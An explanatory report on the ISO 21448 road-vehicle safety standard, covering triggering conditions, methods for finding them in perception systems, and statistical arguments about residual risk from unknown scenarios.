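# Triggering conditions in road-vehicle safety standards and the measured sensitivity of perception networks to corrupted images

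## What is a triggering condition?

A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that causes a driving system to behave dangerously even though the system has no fault. The term is used in ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. ISO published it in June 2022 to replace a preliminary specification from 2019. The standard applies to functions that depend on sensing and interpreting the surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless operation.

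ISO (2022) gives the example of a car travelling on a highway with automated emergency braking switched on. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes at "X g for Y seconds" (ISO leaves the figures blank). The hazardous behaviour is the braking. The functional insufficiency, the weakness in the system that made the mistake possible, is in perception, and ISO suggests low accuracy or a misclassification by the algorithm. The triggering condition is "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign", but ISO does not say what that circumstance was. It can hardly be the sign alone, since the same car presumably passes thousands of signs without braking. Something about this sign, the light or the angle of approach made the difference, and a developer has to find out what it was before writing the condition down.

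### From condition to harm

ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers cases where the system fails to catch a foreseeable misuse by the driver. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. A scene includes weather, lighting, road layout and other road users, and can also include the state of the car itself, such as its tyre pressure. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) cites a definition that admits only conditions outside the vehicle, whereas under ISO's wording a driver who turns on a highway function in a city can also be part of the trigger.

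Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. With an insufficiency of specification, the developers left something out or got it wrong when they wrote down what the system should do, for instance by omitting an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a detector. Either kind lies dormant until a triggering condition activates it. For the road sign, with low sun standing in for the circumstance that ISO leaves open, the chain runs as follows:

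1. Low sun behind the sign activates a performance insufficiency in one element of the system, the camera's object detector.
2. The detector reports a vehicle where there is only a sign. ISO calls such an inadequate output of a single element an output insufficiency.
3. The output insufficiency, alone or together with those of other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle: it brakes hard.
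4. The behaviour causes a hazard, a "potential source of harm". Here it is the prospect of a collision from behind.
5. The hazard coincides with a scenario in which it can hurt someone, say a truck following closely. The combination is a hazardous event.
6. If nobody involved can bring the event under control, harm follows.

Whether step 2 leads to step 3 depends on the design. If a radar can overrule the camera, the camera's weakness becomes dangerous only when something also activates a weakness in the radar. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency. The duration of an error also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, consider the opposite error, in which a detector overlooks an obstacle. Missing it in a single camera frame may briefly delay braking, and the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle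 during the approach, the car runs out of room to stop. They conclude that the danger usually comes from a pattern of errors over time, and they criticise ISO 21448 for lacking the concepts to specify such a pattern.

Steps 1 and 5 have separate probabilities. Occurrence is the chance of meeting the triggering condition, and exposure is the chance of being in a situation where the hazard can do harm. A car that brakes for signs only on empty roads is much less dangerous than one that does so in dense traffic. The triggering condition and the harmful situation may also tend to occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that ISO requires developers to account for this dependence if they use exposure to argue that the risk is low.

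ISO separates a potential triggering condition from an established one. If an engineer suspects that low sun can initiate the reaction, low sun is a potential triggering condition until someone shows that it can, and a triggering condition after that. The definitions set no standard of proof, and showing this can be hard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of an obstacle's colour, which certainly changes the camera image but "may or may not be responsible" for a particular miss. They always count the missed object itself as part of the triggering condition, so the task is to identify what else belongs to it.

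ISO applies the same causal distinction to driver misuse. Activating a highway function in town, where the car then ignores a stop sign, is direct misuse, and ISO counts it as a potential triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising a highway assistant is indirect misuse. ISO does not count it as a trigger because it does not cause the system's error, although the sleeping driver can no longer correct that error.

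Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all rest on "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor its older companion ISO 26262 defines. The figures in ISO 21448 show hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition activating a functional insufficiency, but using that as its definition would be circular. The gap matters in practice because UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German law treats compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Putze and colleagues instead define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

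The definitions identify triggering conditions by the harm they lead to, so fog or a sign is a triggering condition only for a particular system that reacts to it in a particular way. Putze and colleagues give an example in which one circumstance exposes two weaknesses. An automated car is driving behind a truck with ice plates on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the load only to a limited extent, so the car does not increase its distance, which is already a hazardous behaviour. When the ice falls, a badly specified evasive manoeuvre may cause the car to swerve into the next lane or roll over. A developer who had linked "ice on trucks" only to the sensor limitation would have missed the danger from the manoeuvre.

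### Why the older standard does not cover the case

Carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. Its scope is "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). It covers random hardware failures, such as a failed memory chip, and systematic ones, such as a programming error. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this approach assumes a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the ISO 26262 series takes the intended functionality to be safe.

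In the road-sign case, the camera can deliver a clean image and the processor can carry out every instruction correctly. An identical backup computer would detect the same nonexistent vehicle. Under ISO 26262, developers look for the part that departed from its specification, and here there may be none.

Braking for a sign could be called a malfunction, since it departs from what the designers intended. The introduction to ISO 21448 allows that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults", but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. The boundary between the standards is therefore more a division of labour than a finding about causes. ISO's overview assigns system faults to ISO 26262, the functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence to ISO 21448, and attacks on a vehicle's security to ISO/SAE 21434.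 It divides the effects of weather and other surroundings among several standards.

ISO says a fault-free system can behave dangerously because it cannot perceive its environment correctly, or because it is not robust to "sensor input variations" or diverse environmental conditions. It adds that these factors are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. So by ISO's account, a network that goes wrong because its input has changed slightly falls within the subject of ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*), whether or not the standard's method suits it. The text may change, as ISO's committee began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026.

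### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. Area 2 holds the known hazardous scenarios and area 3 the unknown hazardous ones. The other two areas hold the known and unknown harmless scenarios. When an engineer traces the unwanted braking to low sun behind signs, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, although it was just as dangerous before.

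Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, summarise the clause as giving the developer a different task in each of the two hazardous areas. For area 2, the developer evaluates the risk explicitly and modifies the function if the risk is too high. For area 3, the developer has to show, by a suitable testing strategy, that the probability of meeting such a scenario and getting a dangerous reaction is acceptably small. They also pass on a warning that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which diagrams of the four areas tend to obscure. A single common or severe scenario can carry more risk than many rare or mild ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a 2023 literature review, adds that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set and instead offers sixteen methods of evaluating residual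 risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures.

The operational design domain, or ODD, limits how many scenarios count. ISO defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function", where "designed" means "specified". The conditions may concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself, including its speed and what its sensors can perceive. A developer who excludes heavy snow from the ODD need not show that the car drives safely in it, but somebody must still keep the car out of the snow. Koopman and Widen argue that this task, which a human operator used to perform, falls by default to the automated system once there is no driver, and that the system needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change without notice. Narrowing the ODD also requires someone to describe what to exclude, and it is much less clear how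 to do that for "whatever makes the detector misread a sign" than for snow.

No developer can bring the risk to zero, so the standard needs to state how much is tolerable. ISO takes the idea of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, where it means risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The acceptance criterion makes this idea usable. It may be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, or it may be a comparison. For example, ISO suggests that the tug of an unwanted lane-keeping intervention should perhaps be no worse than a gust of side wind. A validation target is the "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as a certain number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour. For the car that brakes at signs, the criterion might be a maximum rate of rear-end collisions, and the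 target a number of hours without a single false braking. Because the criterion concerns harm and the target concerns a test result, relating them requires a calculation with its own assumptions.

Developers gather all this in a safety case. Koopman and Widen quote the definition in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, which describes a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A list of triggering conditions, with the system's tested response to each, would be one part of the evidence. The quality of the argument depends in part on how complete the list is.

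### How a perception network learns

The detector in a modern vehicle is usually a neural network, which uses the pixel values of an image to calculate a list of boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians. The training program repeatedly measures how far the network's boxes differ from the human ones and changes each weight slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network also finds most vehicles in images outside the training set, although developers never gave it a definition of a vehicle.

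A reviewer can read a conventional cruise-control rule, such as "stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front", think of a wet road, and see that two seconds may be too short. Reviewers cannot check a network's weights this way. The weights can be inspected, but no single weight means "signs are flat" or "ignore glare", and engineers have no reliable way to tell from all the weights together what the network will do with an unfamiliar image. They can instead review the choice of training images, the training procedure and the test results. The specification lacks detail for a related reason. ISO equates the intended functionality with the specified one, but no one can fully describe in writing what a vehicle looks like from every side in every light, so labelled examples are used in place of a full description.

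Developers mostly learn a network's triggering conditions by observing its failures and looking for what they have in common. This works when the common element has a name, like fog or low sun. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448, despite its attention to the unknown, is based on the assumption that developers can arrive at "complete-enough specifications" before they release a vehicle. But experimenters have also found networks whose output changes between two nearly identical images, with no difference that a person would name as the cause. It is unclear whether developers can list the conditions that make such a network fail.

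## How does ISO 21448 have developers look for triggering conditions?

Developers who follow ISO 21448 describe the system, work out how it could behave dangerously, look for circumstances that could cause that behaviour, change the design where necessary and test the result. After a change they repeat these steps, because a new sensor or rule can introduce new weaknesses. One example that can illustrate the steps is a car with automatic pedestrian braking that approaches a woman crossing the road at dusk.

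### From specification to tests

Under Clause 5, on specification and design, the developer describes the function, the sensors and algorithms that carry it out, and the weaknesses already known. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the 2019 edition to a generic highway system for the US transportation department. They note that this description needs more detail than its equivalent under ISO 26262, which does not require the developer to name the hardware. A developer has to know whether a sensor is a camera or a radar before looking for its weaknesses. For the pedestrian system, the developer would record that it detects pedestrians with a camera and that the camera's images get worse in low light.

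In Clause 6 the developer derives hazards from this description, leaving their causes for later. Becker and colleagues paired each hazard with a general situation, such as a multi-lane interstate with people permitted at the roadside. They left weather and the behaviour of other drivers out of the situations because they considered these later as "triggering events", their term for triggering conditions. The developer analyses a pairing further if it could injure someone and the people involved could not easily control it. Unlike ISO 26262, the SOTIF process does not grade the danger by integrity level. The developer also sets the acceptance criteria in this clause. In the pedestrian example, the hazardous behaviour is braking too late or not at all, and the developer takes this behaviour and its tolerable rate into Clause 7.

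Clause 7 covers the search, which ISO divides among planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. The software that interprets the camera image has no separate heading and presumably falls under sensors. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis written with support from the car supplier Bosch, summarises the clause as identifying potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then deciding whether the system's expected response to each is acceptable. If it is, the developer can plan the tests; otherwise, the design has to change.

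Clause 8 covers the changes a developer can make. Adee lists improvements to the system, such as better calibration, a different type of sensor, a better recognition algorithm or a check for a blocked lens. The developer can also restrict the function, for instance by switching it off at times of day when the camera is likely to be blind, or hand control back to the driver. For the woman at dusk, the options might be an infrared camera, a lower speed after sunset or a warning. The developer then adds the chosen change to the Clause 5 specification and repeats the analysis on the altered system.

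Once the expected responses look acceptable, the developer draws up a test strategy under Clause 9 and tests the known scenarios under Clause 10, which has separate headings for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. The standard's introduction mentions deliberately injecting potential triggering conditions and running simulations that include the real software or hardware. The pedestrian system's developer might add artificial glare to recorded dusk images, run them through the detector, and later drive the whole car towards a moving dummy at sunset. According to Adee, the risk from the known hazardous scenarios must satisfy the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may lead to unreasonable risk. The results feed into the evaluation of unknown scenarios in Clause 11.

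The clauses leave developers a good deal of freedom. The vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, working from a committee draft, objected in its summary *ISO 21448 SOTIF* that ISO does not explain how to combine simulation with proving grounds and real driving, "although this combination is crucial". The search methods are optional because ISO puts its guidance on them in Annex B, which is "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements.

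### Cause trees, failure modes and unsafe commands

A cause tree starts from a dangerous outcome and works backwards. It is ISO's adaptation of the fault tree, a diagram that engineers have long used to trace accidents to broken parts. For example, analysts might write "the car does not brake for the pedestrian" at the top and list the ways this could happen below it: the car never detects her, detects her and then loses track of her, or expects her to stop at the kerb. An OR gate joins these because any one of them is enough. If the car has both a camera and a radar, the "never detects her" branch contains an AND gate, because both sensors must miss her. The camera's branch ends in potential triggering conditions, such as glare or a dark coat against a dark hedge.

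Adee objects that a fault tree rests on assumptions that rarely hold on the road. It assumes that each event either happens or does not, but daylight fades gradually. It assumes that a cause always produces its effect, whereas weak light only makes a missed detection more likely. It also treats the events at the bottom of the tree as independent, although weather affects many of them at once.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the last assumption can matter. Suppose that at dusk the camera misses a pedestrian on 1 approach in 100, and so does the radar. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together on 1 approach in 10,000. Now suppose that it rains on 1 approach in 10, and that each sensor misses the pedestrian on 1 in 10 of the rainy approaches and never on the dry ones. Each sensor still fails on 1 approach in 100, but both fail together on 1 in 1,000, even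 if their misses are independent of each other in rain. A fault tree that assumes independence across all approaches therefore understates the rate of joint failure tenfold. Adee mentions remedies, including a gate that carries a conditional probability and a correction factor for dependent events, but reports that the literature makes limited use of the conditional gate. The objection therefore applies more to how people use fault trees than to what fault trees can express.

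Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Analysts ask how each element of the system could give an inadequate output, then trace the consequences for the vehicle. A row for the camera's detector might list "misses pedestrian" as the failure, "low contrast" as a possible cause, "no braking" as the effect and "radar" as the countermeasure. A row for the radar would list the camera as its countermeasure. Because each row covers only one failure, both rows can look harmless, and rain that disturbs both sensors may appear in neither. Adee considers the restriction to single failures a major shortcoming.

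Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits fault-free systems better. It starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. The analysts proceed as follows:

1. They name the losses to prevent, here an injured pedestrian.
2. They draw the control loop, showing which part of the system gives which commands and what feedback it receives.
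3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe: if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. For each unsafe command, they ask why the controller might act in that way.

In the pedestrian case, "no brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path" is an unsafe control action. The controller might fail to brake because it wrongly registers the road as clear, and the analysts then ask what could cause that error.

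Becker and colleagues carried out this kind of analysis for a system that steers a car within its lane and changes lanes on divided highways, with a driver who must take over on request. The system's relevant commands were to adjust the sideways position, change lanes and ask the driver to take over. The team also considered how the driver might use the steering wheel, the pedals and the on-off switch. They identified four hazards. The car could leave its lane or the road, move into an occupied lane, stop a lane change halfway, or interfere with a more important safety system. They had also listed two hazards of driver misuse, including a botched transfer of control, but moved these to the triggering events because they decided that they were causes of the other four.

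Adee reproduces a row from ISO's own STPA example, in which a highway pilot fails to brake before a collision because it has inadequate feedback about an obstacle. The causes listed include a badly mounted or blocked sensor, electromagnetic interference and a message that arrives late because the data bus is busy. Some of these could also appear in an ISO 26262 analysis. None concerns the obstacle's appearance, which is likely to cause errors in a trained detector. STPA leads analysts to ask why the system might treat the road as clear, but they must answer from their own knowledge of cameras and networks. Adee adds that the method cannot represent a cause that only sometimes produces its effect.

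### Lists of factors and guide words

To avoid depending entirely on what comes to mind, developers can work from a list of things that vary on the road. The 2019 edition offered eight categories of environmental conditions for this purpose. Becker and colleagues extended them with the codes that US officials use to record fatal crashes, and obtained 210 variables:

| Kind of variable | Number | Examples |
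|---|---|---|
| Constant over much of a trip | 31 | type of road, type of lane |
| Fixed in one place | 45 | curve, hill, bridge |
| Changing, but part of normal driving | 84 | rain |
| Unusual | 50 | aggressive driver, pedestrian darting into the road |

The analysts combined these variables with the known limits of each sensor and algorithm and with the results of the STPA. They identified 59 potential triggering events from limits of the system and 22 from foreseeable misuse, along with 126 example measures against them. The crash codes led them to cases they might otherwise have overlooked. For instance, the system may follow the car in front when lane markings disappear, and the crash codes include drivers who swerve. The analysts proposed comparing the leading car's path with landmarks beside the road. The code for crosswinds led them to note that a camera cannot detect wind.

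Becker and colleagues describe the 210 variables as an aid to brainstorming, not a complete list or a checklist. Crash records are also biased toward situations that human drivers failed to handle, so they are unlikely to have a code for a road sign that only a neural network would mistake for a truck. The study included no simulation or road tests, so all 59 events are still *potential* triggering conditions in ISO's current vocabulary.

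Guide words make the brainstorming more methodical. They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to examine a plant pipe by pipe. The engineers combine a quantity such as flow or temperature with a word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and ask what the combination would mean. Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), replacing the plant with the formation of an image. Analysts apply the guide words at each stage as light leaves a source, passes through the air, reflects off objects, and enters a lens and an image sensor.

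For the woman crossing at dusk, a team might write down the following.

| Stage and quantity | Guide word | What it suggests | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources: number | more | An oncoming car's headlights beside her | Glare hides her outline |
| Air: transparency | less | Drizzle | Contrast falls with distance |
| Pedestrian: visible parts | part of | A parked car hides her legs | Only her upper body appears |
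| Pedestrian: outline | other than | She is carrying a large umbrella | Her shape is unfamiliar |
| Pedestrian: contrast with background | reverse | She changes from darker than the background to lighter | For a while she barely stands out |
| Windscreen: surface | as well as | A raindrop in front of the lens | Part of her is distorted |
| Image sensor: exposure time | more | The camera gathers light for longer | Movement blurs her |
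| Image sensor: exposure control | late | The car has just left a brightly lit tunnel | The first images are too dark |

The word "reverse" produces the least obvious entry. In daylight, a woman in a dark coat can look darker than the road behind her. After nightfall, the headlights make her look brighter than the unlit background. In between, she and the background may be almost equally bright for a time. A team that tested only at noon and midnight would miss this period, so the developer can repeat the same crossing every few minutes around sunset.

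For the entry on exposure time, the developer can measure the effect of motion blur. If the woman walks at 1.5 metres per second, she moves 1.5 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure and 4.5 centimetres during a 30-millisecond one, and her swinging legs move further. The developer can run the detector on images with increasing blur and see at what level it starts to miss her. If it does miss her, the potential triggering condition becomes an established one and Clause 8 applies. The developer might then use a more sensitive image sensor, which needs a shorter exposure.

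The procedure works less well at the next stage, the neural network. The team can still combine "other than" with the network's output and write "reports no pedestrian", but this only restates the failure and doesn't suggest what might cause it. Physical knowledge of the lens and the air lets the team get from a guide word to conditions on the road, but it has no comparable theory of the network. The umbrella is in the table because somebody guessed that training images contain few umbrellas.

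### Checking the experts against data

Developers can use recorded drives to check whether the factors experts list matter, and sometimes to find factors the experts missed. Adee reviewed methods published up to 2022 and found that many relied on experts alone. Others also used data, but still relied on experts, manufacturers' specifications or the literature for new triggering conditions.

Adee's own method begins with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network avoids several of the fault tree's restrictions. A factor can have more than two states, make a miss more likely without making it certain, and influence several other factors. Weather, for example, can change both the light and the chance that a sensor overlooks a vehicle. Experts draw the arrows, and the probabilities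 come from labelled recordings.

Adee tried the method on a system that detects vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The first version of the network related missed vehicles to four factors: occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle), truncation (part of it lies outside the field of view), reflection and weather. Adee mapped where misses occurred under each state of a factor, such as rain or sun for weather. A second algorithm then used statistical tests to select scenes for closer study and searched them for causes missing from the network. It flagged traffic density, which Adee added to the network as a new triggering condition before repeating the analysis with low, medium and high traffic.

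The experiment shows that data can add an item to an expert list, though the new item was ordinary and an expert could have thought of it beforehand. Adee's method also needs a person to look at the selected scenes and name what they have in common, so it works only if the scenes share something a person can name. One scene in the thesis includes cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the human labels, so some of the apparent sensor error may come from the labelling.

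Rare conditions are another difficulty, which Adee acknowledges as a limitation of the work. Suppose that a condition appears in 1 recording out of 100,000 and doubles the miss rate from 5% to 10%. A million recordings would include about ten with the condition, and the expected number of misses among them would be 1 instead of 0.5. No statistical test can tell the two rates apart with so few recordings. A developer can search for more recordings of a rare condition, but only after someone suspects that the condition matters.

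Adee writes that ISO 21448 offers several techniques for finding triggering conditions but no argument that together they find them all. Adee distinguishes uncertainty due to chance, uncertainty due to limited knowledge, and "ontological" uncertainty, which is about things nobody has thought of, and holds that the ontological kind never disappears entirely on open roads. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed seem to agree, as they thought it unlikely that developers would ever find all the unknown hazardous scenarios.

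### Disturbances derived from sensor physics

Japanese carmakers have tried to make the list of triggering conditions more systematic. Their association, JAMA, published a safety evaluation framework, and ISO adopted its approach in ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation that also appears in the bibliography of ISO 21448. The framework distinguishes disturbances of traffic, such as cars cutting in, of vehicle control, such as gusts of wind or slippery surfaces, and of perception. It organizes perception disturbances by the physical principles of each sensor.

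This approach is attractive because there are fewer physical mechanisms to list than weather conditions. Fog, smoke, road spray and dust look different to a driver, but all of them scatter light between the object and the camera and so reduce contrast. An engineer who has considered the full range of scattering has covered this effect for all of them, and for anything else suspended in the air. The same reasoning applies to absorption, reflection, stray light and image-sensor noise, and, for radar, to echoes that arrive indirectly and signals from other radars. If a change in the signal must come from one of a limited number of mechanisms, a developer can argue that the list is complete without claiming to have imagined every situation on the road.

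This is the strongest claim to completeness among the methods described here, and it is reasonable for the signal that leaves the sensor if the developer also considers mechanisms acting together. It does not extend to the network that interprets the signal. Developers can use optics to predict how much contrast a pedestrian loses in fog of a given density, but not the contrast at which a particular detector stops detecting her, or whether it detects her again at a slightly lower one. They have to measure this for each network, and in principle again after each retraining. Some triggering conditions also involve no disturbance of the signal. For example, a detector may miss a woman behind a large umbrella in a clear, undistorted photograph.

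The physical list is still useful for testing the network, because the developer can use it to choose which quantities to vary and over what range. But the tests only measure the network at the chosen points, and the developer has no physical law for predicting what happens between them. A few points may be enough if the detector gets steadily worse as the fog thickens, but testing more points gives much less assurance when its output changes erratically between neighbouring values.

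### The second edition

ISO is revising ISO 21448, but the 2022 edition is still the published one. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO's committee began studying a working draft in July 2026, an early stage that comes before the public enquiry. ISO published the first edition fourteen months after its enquiry vote closed in April 2021. The new edition's scope statement is identical to the 2022 one, so it doesn't show whether the committee will change the search for triggering conditions.

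## How does a developer argue that the risk from unknown conditions is acceptable?

Any search for triggering conditions will miss some, and ISO 21448 does not require developers to find them all. Under Clauses 11 and 12, they have to show that the risk from the conditions they missed is acceptably low. The simplest evidence comes from driving the finished car for a long time and counting dangerous events. Developers can then calculate an upper limit on the rate of these events without knowing what causes them.

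### What the two clauses require

Clause 11, on unknown scenarios, takes up about two pages of a roughly 180-page document. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the clause as requiring the developer to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria set in Clause 6. The recommended methods include searching real roads for new scenarios and running long-term tests with a fleet.

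Under Clause 12, reviewers go through the results of all the earlier steps, with no further driving, and the developer argues that the car has achieved SOTIF. That argument is the basis for a recommendation on release.

It is less clear how much of the argument has to be numerical. Reichenbächer and colleagues read the standard as requiring statistical tests for the unknown scenarios. Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9, where developers set the criteria and plan the tests, allow them to evaluate every risk qualitatively. However, most of the rationales ISO offers for an acceptance criterion are quantitative, such as that the system is at least as good as existing ones or prevents more harm than it causes. Putze and colleagues also point out that a developer who adopts a maximum rate of harm has to quantify the residual risk.

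The informative Annex C gives an example for automatic emergency braking in which false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The developer calculates the average distance between collisions by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. To be cautious, the developer uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, and can add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues note that the comparison is already strict in one respect, because many false brakings end without a collision.

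### How many hours without an event?

The annex uses the Poisson distribution to convert such a criterion into a test length. This distribution describes how many events happen in a given time if they occur independently at a constant average rate. If a car has λ dangerous events per hour, the expected number in n hours is λn, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn).

Suppose the acceptable limit is one event per 10 million hours. A car exactly at the limit may still get through a short test without an event, by luck. The developer therefore makes the test long enough that such a car would pass only 5% of the time:

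1. Set e^(−λn) equal to 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives λn = ln 20, or about 3.
3. Solve for the test length, n = 3/λ. With λ at one per 10 million hours, n is about 30 million hours.

If a fleet drives n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour would therefore take about 30 million hours without an event, or more than eight years for a thousand cars driving ten hours every day.

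The required test length depends on the confidence level, which ISO leaves open. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's own example uses 67%. By the formula, the developer would need 11 million hours at that level and 46 million at 99%, about 4.2 times as many. Betschinske and colleagues print 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63%. They warn that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

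The test procedure limits the chance that an unacceptable car passes, but it does not give the chance that a car that has passed is acceptable. Calculating the second chance takes Bayesian statistics, in which the developer first states how plausible each possible rate is and then updates this with the test result. The formula in the annex comes from a Bayesian paper on software testing by Littlewood and Wright (1997). If the developer starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the required test is the same 30 million hours. Jeffreys' prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to very low rates and cuts the test to about 19 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues do not accept that a change of statistical method alone justifies a shorter test. They recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an agreed way to include earlier knowledge.

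A car with half the permitted rate of events would complete the 30 million hours without an event only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. The developer therefore needs a car with a rate well below the limit to have a reasonable chance of showing that it meets the limit.

The calculation also depends on where the cars drive. Thirty million hours on the same few motorways would show little about mountain villages, even if both are in the operational design domain. Betschinske and colleagues say the developer must argue separately that the routes cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown. The assumption that events are independent is also doubtful, because a car that brakes for a particular sign will probably do so again the next day. Events can therefore cluster at a few places that a test fleet may never visit.

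### After an event or a software change

If a dangerous event occurs in the 29-millionth hour, the car has failed the test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer modifies the car and starts a new test. The developer may not simply keep driving, because the extra hours would give a bad car another chance to pass.

A developer who plans from the start to tolerate one event needs to drive about 47 million hours for 95% confidence. If the developer instead plans for no events in 30 million hours, and extends the test to 47 million only after seeing one, a car exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, counting passes both at 30 million hours and after the extension. Further extensions would raise that figure.

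Sequential tests let the developer check the results continuously and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Betschinske and colleagues examined an earlier proposal of this kind for driver assistance and found that it compared a barely acceptable car with a worse one, so it did not guarantee that bad cars would fail. With the guarantee restored, the method could shorten the minimum test only if the developer accepted a chance of rejecting good cars above roughly 92%, at 99% confidence. Its main benefit is that the developer need not start again after each event.

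A software change raises a harder problem, because the hours already driven were driven with the old version. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), changing most modules of a driving system means, in principle, repeating the whole validation. Developers often replay recorded sensor data through the new software instead. Betschinske and colleagues accept this if the developer has validated the replay and changed only software. A new or repositioned camera still requires new driving. When the car drives itself, replay is also limited because other drivers in the recording cannot react to anything the new software does differently.

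Retraining a detector after each failure may make the car safer, but it also weakens the claim that the earlier mileage is evidence of safety.

### Adding up the risk from each condition

Putze and colleagues consider a direct proof by mileage infeasible for automated driving and propose to divide the risk into parts that developers can estimate separately. They follow the causal chain from triggering condition (T) to hazardous behaviour (B), hazardous event (E) and harm (H):

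P(H) ≤ sum over all T, B and E of P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of meeting the condition, and the second is the probability that the car then behaves dangerously. The last two are the probability that this happens where somebody could get hurt, and the probability that somebody is then hurt. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a car that sometimes brakes for things that are not there. The "chance of meeting it" is per hour of driving.

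| Condition | Chance of meeting it | Chance of false braking, given the condition | Chance of a vehicle close behind | Chance of injury, given all of these | Injuries per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind a road sign | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 40 |
| Steam rising from a drain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Low bridge after a dip in the road | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

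The total is 70 injuries per billion hours. The limit is 100 per billion hours, or one per 10 million hours, so the car's risk appears acceptable.

Suppose the detector also brakes for polished tanker lorries that reflect the car's own image. The car meets one every 100 hours and brakes for 1 in 500 of them. A vehicle is close behind in 1 in 5 of those cases, and when one is, 1 in 50 cases leads to an injury. That adds 80 injuries per billion hours, for a true total of 150. If nobody has thought of tankers, the table has no row for them, and the developer still calculates 70. Putze and colleagues state that their sets contain the *known* conditions, behaviours and events, and that they assume harm arises only from combinations the developer has identified.

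The formula gives an upper bound for the conditions in the table because the sum counts the overlap twice when two of them occur together. A missing condition lowers the result by an amount that the developer cannot work out from the table.

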